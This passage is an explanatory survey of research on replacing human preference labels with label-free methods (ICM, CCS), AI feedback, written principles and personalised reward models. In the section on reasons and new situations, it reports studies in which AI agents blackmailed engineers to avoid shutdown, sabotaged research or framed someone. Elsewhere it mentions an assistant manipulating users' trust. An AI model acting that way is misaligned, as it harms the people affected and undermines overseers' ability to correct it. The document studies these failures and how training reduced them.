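With Haiku, ICM's labels did slightly better than the same number of human labels, but with Sonnet, 5,000 human labels did better on average. Much of that lead came from two difficult test sets, Chat Hard and one in mathematics, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels therefore helped with some conversations too, and their benefit seems to depend on how hard the comparison is as well as on whether it involves chat or mathematics.

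The experiment also had more human input than the phrase "without supervision" suggests. People wrote the question the model had to answer, "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?", and the pairs of responses came from the company's own preference dataset. The measure of success was agreement with human judgements on Alpaca and RewardBench, or with a production reward model for the Haiku assistants. Yang and colleagues say that human intentions still enter label-free training through the objectives, the starting data, the safety constraints and independent audits. Wen's team say that, with ICM, people would still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

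### A hidden preference for the sun

To find out where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues designed a preference that it couldn't discover. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the "right" answer. Llama 3.1 70B then had to choose the better poem in each pair, and with ICM it did no better than chance.

They say this is because the preference wasn't salient. A concept is salient if the pretrained model already represents it strongly enough to apply it without labelled examples. Llama has a concept of a good poem, but that concept doesn't include mentioning the sun.

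The sun labels probably fit together well, despite the failure. A model that saw a dozen poems about the sun labelled as better could quite possibly guess the thirteenth label. But labels that favoured longer poems, or poems that rhyme, would also be predictable, and the question "which poem is better?" gives the model no reason to choose the sun. Coherence can show that a set of labels follows some rule, but not which rule a particular person has in mind.

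*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) puts this mathematically and argues that the supervision in methods like ICM comes from pretraining. It measures coherence as the log probability, in bits, that the model gives to a set of answers together. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but it conditions each label on all the others instead of only on the ones before it.

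They prove a guarantee for the case where a learner has N labelled examples and chooses its answers by balancing agreement with those labels against coherence. With probability 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = log₂ e − 2 × (coherence of the right answers)

Suppose N is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. If the right answers have a coherence of −10 bits under the model, accuracy is guaranteed to be at least 77%. If their coherence is −100 bits, because they look much less natural to the model, the guarantee drops to 36%.

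So the guarantee is strong only when the pretrained model already gives the right answers high probability, which is close to what "salient" means. It also depends on having labels, and doesn't apply when N, the number of labels, is zero. Qiu et al. only conjecture about when coherence is enough by itself.

### Can consistency pick out the wrong concept?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier label-free method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, had a related problem. CCS tries to tell true claims from false ones using a model's hidden states. The model reads each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and CCS records the hidden state at the end of each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" state from each "Yes" state and the average "No" state from each "No" state, so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate the comparison.

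Next, CCS trains a small classifier, called a probe, that turns each hidden state into a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, the probe minimises

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

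A probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. One that answers "Yes" with full confidence to every claim with an even number of letters, and "No" with full confidence to all the others, would have zero loss but be right about half the time. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency requirement in this way. Its experiments show that CCS and similar methods tend to find whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states. If a character in the prompt expresses an opinion, for instance, the probe may learn to detect whether a claim agrees with that opinion.

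Wen and colleagues accept this objection to CCS but argue that mutual predictability addresses it. Their argument works for features like the number of letters, because a language model would struggle to infer such a rule from other labels. ICM also beat CCS by 10 points on GSM8K, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca. This was despite an advantage given to CCS, which doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers reported whichever direction was more accurate.

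But the reply doesn't cover other features that are easy for the model to infer, such as a character's opinion or the political slant of a claim, which can make labels just as predictable as truth does. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this on several datasets in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Because of the compute ICM requires, they replaced it with bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. Bootstrapping had produced labels of similar accuracy in their earlier work.

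One dataset contained political claims, each labelled for accuracy and for which side it favoured. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods, including bootstrapping, gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. In a second dataset, of comments from news sites, the prompt asked about sexual content, but most methods detected toxicity about as well or better. The exception was bootstrapping, which followed the prompt.

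A third test used primary-school maths solutions. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Accuracy fell more when the irrelevant feature was more salient to the model.

In their experiment most relevant to values, Canavan's team mixed maths solutions with opinions on political questions that have no agreed right answer. A good method would give the correct solutions high scores, the incorrect ones low scores, and the opinions scores in the middle. The team measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths. At 50%, a method's scores varied as much for the opinions as for the maths. No label-free method reached 60%. The mixture is artificial, as the team acknowledges, but the result suggests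 that these methods don't distinguish contested questions from those with right answers. If someone used them to label preference data that included contested questions, the scores would favour some opinions over others without showing that the questions were contested.

Most of the tests in which ICM did well avoid these problems because they have roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, no known feature that is more prominent than the intended one, and an agreed answer to every question. Canavan and colleagues argue that real uses often won't meet these conditions. They also point out that the failure can go unnoticed, because people are most likely to use a label-free method where they have no labels to check it against.

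### Moral judgements

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On everyday judgements, such as whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat, ICM raised accuracy from 65% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The gains were smaller on comparisons of how pleasant two outcomes were, where accuracy rose from 52% to 60% for Llama and from 49% to 60% for Mistral.

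These questions came from the ETHICS benchmark, which collected several human labels for each scenario and discarded ambiguous scenarios, so the results mainly concern shared values. In one comparison question, two people play hide and seek with a younger brother, who giggles with delight in one version and gets tired enough to nap in the other. Neither version is wrong, so the model has to judge a difference of degree, which may make comparison questions harder.

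The same study reports that ICM failed a test of social bias in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for the chat models. The test lists human rights for different groups of people, such as the right of women to equal pay, and the desired answer seems to be "true" for every one. The result needs caution because a method that labelled everything true would get a perfect score, and labelling everything the same is a known failure of ICM.

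### The opinions of groups

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) gave ICM a harder test, labelling values on which groups disagree. They told a model whose values to represent, such as those of people in Turkey or of US Republicans, and ICM labelled survey questions from that group's point of view. A chat model received these labels as examples and predicted the group's most common answers to other questions. The table shows its accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B.

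| Test | Groups | ICM's labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | 13 countries | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| OpinionQA | Democrats, Republicans and Independents | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Persona-Tailoring | Four types of user, such as those who want brief facts | 78.7 | 79.2 |

A control run used the same questions in the prompt, with labels as accurate as ICM's but less coherent. Accuracy fell by about eight points on both surveys, and on GlobalOpinionQA these examples gave no benefit. The control had the same format, so familiarity with the format can't explain ICM's gain on GlobalOpinionQA.

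Two differences could explain the apparent conflict with the entropy test on individual values. ICM uses the relationships between answers to different questions, which the entropy reward ignored. Its targets were also groups named in the prompt, such as Republicans or people in Turkey, and pretraining text contains a great deal about what those groups tend to think. Nobody has written about the opinions of most individual survey respondents.

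The averages hide differences between groups. With ICM's labels, scores rose a lot for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. They rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

An example from Qiu and colleagues may help to explain the result for Independents. Suppose 30% of people have mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest have it on neither, with 17.5% choosing each of four combinations of other sauces. Mayonnaise isn't the most popular choice for either food, but mayonnaise on both is the most common combination, so coherence favours it. ICM should likewise be better at representing people whose opinions form a familiar combination. Independents often take some positions from each party, so their most common answers may not form such a combination.

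Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the weak results come from groups that are rare in pretraining text, and that a little human input can correct them. They took the three countries with the lowest scores, supplied the real label for the question where ICM was least certain, and ran the search again. They did this once in each of four rounds of testing, using four real labels per country. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four labels were for randomly chosen questions.

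A single label per round had a surprisingly large effect. Perhaps the first search had settled on a pattern that was coherent but largely reversed, like the second row in the honesty example, and one fixed label was enough to correct it. The effect may also be partly luck, since every run used the same random seed. Rarity can't fully explain why results were weaker for some countries, since Britain was one of the three weakest and English-language text contains plenty of British opinion.

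All of these tests define a group's values as its most common answers, so they leave out members who disagree with the majority. Mahbub and colleagues leave modelling individual users to future work.

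## What can human preference data supply that the model cannot?

When a labeller picks response A over response B, the choice can indicate several things at once: which standard to apply, whose opinion counts, how to settle a question on which people disagree, and what this one person likes. Wen and colleagues' label-free method did as well as crowdworkers' labels on Alpaca, but it replaced only some of this information, since people still chose the question and the measure of success.

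The table shows what can do each job. "AI feedback" means that a language model, instead of a person, judges which response is better.

| Job | Pretraining | Written instruction | AI feedback | Fresh human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the standard to apply | Supplies concepts, but doesn't choose between them | Usually enough | Applies a standard that people have named | Useful when people can't describe what they want |
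| Saying whose values count | Favours whoever wrote most of the text | Can do it | Can't do it | Needed if the public is to decide |
| Settling contested cases | Gives the most common view | Works only if it covers the case | Gives an answer, but judges differ | Needed |
| Revealing one person's preferences | Covers typical tastes | Covers what the person can describe | Guesses | A few choices help a lot |
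| Covering new questions | Offers only analogies | Works better with reasons than with bare rules | Works where familiar values apply | Needed where they don't |
| Checking whether training worked | Can't do it | Sets the criteria | Does routine checks | Needed to check the judges |

Preference labels can tell a model which standard to apply, but this is the easiest of their uses to replace with a written instruction. Wen and colleagues' method couldn't discover the hidden preference for poems about the sun, but a one-sentence instruction would very probably have conveyed it. Labels are more useful where people can't describe what they want, and Spangher and colleagues found that part of what people prefer shows up only in their choices.

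### Written principles in place of labels

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, makes written standards the basis of training. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, a short list of principles replaces human labels for harmlessness:

1. People write the principles.
2. The model answers prompts, criticises its answers in light of the principles and rewrites them. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
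3. The model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. These choices train a reward model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

In step 3, the model sees one principle at a time. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* that this leaves open which principle has priority when two conflict. The number of principles on each side can then decide. Suppose ten principles are equally likely to come up, and for some pair of responses, eight favour the cautious one and two favour the frank one. The cautious response gets 80% of the labels, so a Bradley–Terry reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. Adding five more principles that favour frankness shrinks the lead to ln(8/7), or about 0.13, so whoever writes the list may set a priority without meaning to.

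Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on a model's judgements. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarises the best-known comparison of AI and human feedback, by Lee and colleagues. Human evaluators had no significant preference between the resulting models for summaries and helpful dialogue, and rated the AI-feedback model more harmless. Critics attribute many such gains to using a judge much stronger than the model in training, but this can't be the whole explanation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that the method also worked when the two models started from the same point.

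Judging summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness depends mostly on shared values, which pretraining text covers well. The judge model may also have been trained on human preference data. The economics survey adds that labels made this way can be traced only to the text or model that produced them, and no longer to a sample of people.

### Reasons and new situations

Human labels cover only the kinds of situation that labellers saw. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behaviour in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted mostly of chat conversations without tool use. They think the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from stories in its pretraining text.

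They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and tested it on three temptations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Share of tests with misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with the model explaining its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that data | about 1% |
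| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data had only 3 million tokens, while the set in the row above had about 85 million. It also gave the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, although it resembled the tests much less.

Claude produced nearly all of this data. For the advice set, it wrote the dilemmas and the answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how Claude should behave. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they filtered the first set of examples with the preference model they used for RLHF than when they used a prompted language model. They think the preference model was a poor judge of this kind of situation. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved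 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

So a written standard that included reasons covered a situation that earlier human feedback had missed. But almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, so the model only had to recognise that a familiar value applied in a new situation. That is easier than deciding a question that divides people. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios.

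### When principles leave the answer open

Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles fails to settle a choice. They had GPT-4o judge each pair of responses in two datasets of human safety preferences on each of 21 principles separately. In 15–20% of the pairs, at least two principles favoured different responses. In others, no principle favoured either response.

Even when the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of these labels were probably careless. But the labellers never saw the 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misapplied some of them, so the figures don't measure labelling errors alone.

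AI feedback always produces an answer to a contested case, but the answer depends on the model. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two reasonable values. One was for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. The team also had three models judge whether responses followed OpenAI's published specification. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges interpreted the same principles differently.

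These requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they show that a developer who uses AI feedback on contested questions partly decides the outcome by choosing which model acts as judge. Fresh human judgements provide a record of people's views on such questions that a fair procedure can then use, though they don't reveal a right answer either.

### Can a fixed text capture values that differ and change?

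Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed description of values, whether a list of principles or a reward model, is enough to keep a very capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three older problems in philosophy:

- **Facts don't settle what ought to happen.** A labeller may choose a response out of conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the data look the same in each case.
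- **Some values have no common measure.** If no scale can rank liberty against equality, a reward function that gives every outcome a number must misrepresent them.
- **Concepts change as AI changes the world.** A developer trains a model to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. The model later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. The old training data can't distinguish these two kinds of transparency, because nobody had needed the distinction.

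Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies undermine each other. For example, a developer can keep several objectives instead of one, but preference data can't determine which to keep, and the objectives may change meaning.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) suggests a reply based on how courts have long handled the same problem. Legislators can't foresee every case, so judges combine general principles with precedents, and each decision guides later ones. Developers could similarly give models worked cases along with principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) accepts that every principle needs interpretation and concludes that developers should record these interpretations and keep them open to review.

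A fixed text can also refer to a process whose decisions change, though people then have to keep making those decisions. For example, according to *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority.

Spizzirri partly agrees, arguing that the trap occurs only when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, and that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools under human supervision.

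The second problem seems to prove less than Spizzirri needs. A hospital committee with one kidney and two patients must also choose between values that have no common measure. Either choice loses something, but that doesn't show that a committee chooses better than a written rule. The argument from changing concepts supports fresh human input more directly, since no existing text can contain a decision about a distinction nobody has drawn yet.

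Spizzirri cites the 2025 study of blackmail and similar behaviour as evidence that the danger is real. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced that behaviour with data built around a written constitution, so a better text and better training helped a lot in this case. Their result does not show whether the same approach would work for values that are still changing.

### How many choices reveal one person's preferences?

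Most reward models learn one standard for everybody. A personalised reward model also takes in some of a user's earlier choices, and it can need surprisingly few. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracy on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers:

| Earlier choices from each user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Three choices, each between two responses, have only eight possible outcomes, so on their own they can sort people into at most eight groups. That is far from a full description of anyone. The model has to get the rest from other people's data and from the content of the conversations.

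A method that uses few choices from each user can therefore still need many in total. In experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 labelled pairs from each user in the training group, then 50 from each new user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) reports a method that beat its rivals with only one example from a new user, but that method had also first learned from other users how preferences tend to vary.

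A model can also supplement a small amount of human data with labels of its own. *PerSPL* (2026) starts with a limited number of comparisons per user and adds a large shared pool of unlabelled responses. The reward model gives these responses pseudo-labels that differ from user to user. This resembles the label-free methods, except that each person's real choices guide the labelling.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a few hundred labelled examples to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. The classifier then labels a much larger dataset, which cuts the human labelling needed by a factor of 100. The paper also finds that preferred and rejected responses form separate clusters inside a language model, but that alignment training can erase this separation for unusual preferences. If so, a model trained to suit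 most people may be a poor starting point for adapting to everyone else. Language models did almost all of the judging in these experiments, so the gains need further confirmation from human judges.

Demographic details can't replace a person's own choices. Jiang and colleagues found that adding these details to a person's value statements did not significantly improve GPT-4o's performance.

### What pooling loses

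A reward model for everybody has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and sometimes no set of scores can match the majority preference on every pair of responses. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle. It gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair instead of a two-thirds majority.

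Treating disagreement as noise also discards information. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites research in which people's preferences diverged on over 30% of examples, for systematic reasons.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that how to combine labels should depend on what they are for. If annotators judge whether a drug dose is correct, disagreement is mostly error and taking the majority label makes sense. If the question is whether a community finds a word offensive, the split is the answer, so when 60% of annotators say yes, the training data should record 60% instead of "yes".

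Other methods don't pool annotators' preferences right away. Coyne discusses jury learning, which models each annotator individually and lets the developer choose which people decide, and in what proportions. Another method gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly. Neither removes the conflict between annotators, but both make the choice of whose values count explicit, whereas with simple pooling it depends on who happened to do the labelling.

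### Weaknesses of human labels

Human labels can be a poor record of what people value. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI responses and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation secretly swapped in the response they had rejected. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that people had no firm reasons for many of their choices, though it doesn't show that the original choices were random, because the swap came afterwards.

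Wu also flipped some of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of the labels flipped, but flipping 16% was enough to halve the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses. For a larger model, the gap halved when 33% were flipped. Errors did the most damage on close comparisons, where people are least sure of their choices.

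With half the preference labels flipped, they carried no information. Picking the best of 64 responses with a reward model trained on these labels was no better than picking at random, yet the winning score kept rising as the number of candidates grew. So a reward model trained on bad human data can fail like a confidence reward, with the score rising without any improvement in quality.

AI judges have related problems. Wu told language models which response they had chosen and then pressed them to change that choice. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%.

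As with votes among a model's samples, adding labellers reduces random errors but not shared biases. If 70% of labellers prefer flattery, a majority vote among nine will favour the flattering response about 90% of the time. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that feedback is often socially biased, so a model trained on it can learn to seek approval instead of serving the user's goals.

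Labellers also need to recognise a good answer, as Dung and Mai point out. They often can't do this on hard tasks, such as telling which of two blog authors is a man. Researchers in "scalable oversight" study whether people working with AI can supervise tasks that are too hard for people alone.

Finally, labellers may be wrong about what the model can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Suppose arriving by the short road is worth 10 points, arriving by the long road 7, and driving off the cliff −100. If the car falls with probability p, the short road is better only when

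10(1 − p) − 100p > 7

which means that p must be below 2.7%. A labeller who overestimates the car's skill will choose the cliff road, and training may then teach a mediocre driver to take it. Something similar could happen if a labeller prefers a chatbot's confident medical answer to one that sends the user to a pharmacist. Dandekar and colleagues confirmed in a study with people that changing what labellers believe about an agent's abilities changes their preferences. Better information for labellers might therefore help as much as more labels.

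### Checking whether training worked

AI judges can do much of the routine evaluation, but a judge that people have checked once can become unreliable as the model being trained changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained models on rewards that stood in for experts' judgements. Agreement between these rewards and the experts fell during reinforcement learning. In some cases, quality as judged by the experts was declining even while the rewards still correlated positively with their judgements. Experts therefore have to judge new outputs as training goes on.

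Razeghi explains why a stored set of responses isn't enough either. If each response either passes or fails, the failure rate on the model's own responses can differ from the rate on the stored set by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all responses. If 2% of the stored responses fail and the distance is 0.3, the model's own failure rate could be as high as 32%.

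### Is there a proof checker for values?

A proof checker gives the same result regardless of who runs it or how confident the model is. The closest equivalent for an individual's values is to check the model's predictions against that person's survey answers, which the model hasn't seen. This measures how well the model predicts what someone says they value, but not whether they would still say so after more thought or experience. Three other sources of evidence might help test that.

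Human preference data can include users' later regret. A user who asks for help with an angry resignation letter at midnight may prefer an encouraging response at the time, but wish a week later that the assistant had suggested waiting. That later judgement draws on experience that no labeller had, but the assistant may influence it. Wu cites experiments in which misleading people about their earlier choices changed their later choices, including their voting intentions. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that wins so much trust that users approve actions they would otherwise have refused. A reward for low regret could therefore teach a model to persuade users instead of helping them.

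Deliberation could catch some hasty or confused judgements. Wu recommends asking labellers to state their criteria before they choose. A stronger test would be to give the same question to several randomly selected panels and check whether the panels agreed more after discussion than before. If they did, deliberation would have at least some of the repeatability of a proof checker. But agreement could still come from a shared prejudice, and two careful panels might reach different conclusions.

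Observed outcomes come closest to an external check. A doctor can see whether a patient recovered, and a user knows whether the advice got them the job. This works when people already agree on the goal. Outcomes can show that a treatment adds six months of life, but not whether the extra time is worth the pain.

### Labels and authority

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' own judgements to more cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority, meaning that their judgement counts because of who they are.

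A model could, in principle, replace annotators in the first two roles. The InstructGPT paper describes aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences and screening labellers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. A language model that reproduced those preferences more accurately would do the labellers' job better. If the labels are evidence about a fact or about public opinion, a more accurate source is also an improvement.

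A model that can replace human judgements as labels may still be unable to replace them as a source of authority. Suppose a model could predict exactly how a representative panel would vote on a contested question. The developer could learn as much about the panel's opinion from the prediction as from the vote, but the panel wouldn't have decided anything, just as a perfect election forecast doesn't put anyone in office.

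How much this matters depends on the question. Coyne thinks a developer may decide alone whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. But Coyne argues that deciding whether the chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer calls for democratic input, even though the result is a fact. Others doubt that the public needs a direct say in how companies train AI, and Coyne acknowledges that spreading authority can blur who is responsible when a model does harm.

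People can give a model's values authority without supplying hundreds of thousands of labels. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group that represents the public chooses a small number of general principles, and a model then applies them through AI feedback. By contrast, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists mainly Anthropic staff and several Claude models as its authors.

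Asking more annotators doesn't give them authority either. Coyne requires that the group be random or representative and that the developer agree to accept its decisions. If the developer removes annotators who disagree with it, or overrules the group whenever it likes, the group has only given advice, and the developer remains responsible for the result.
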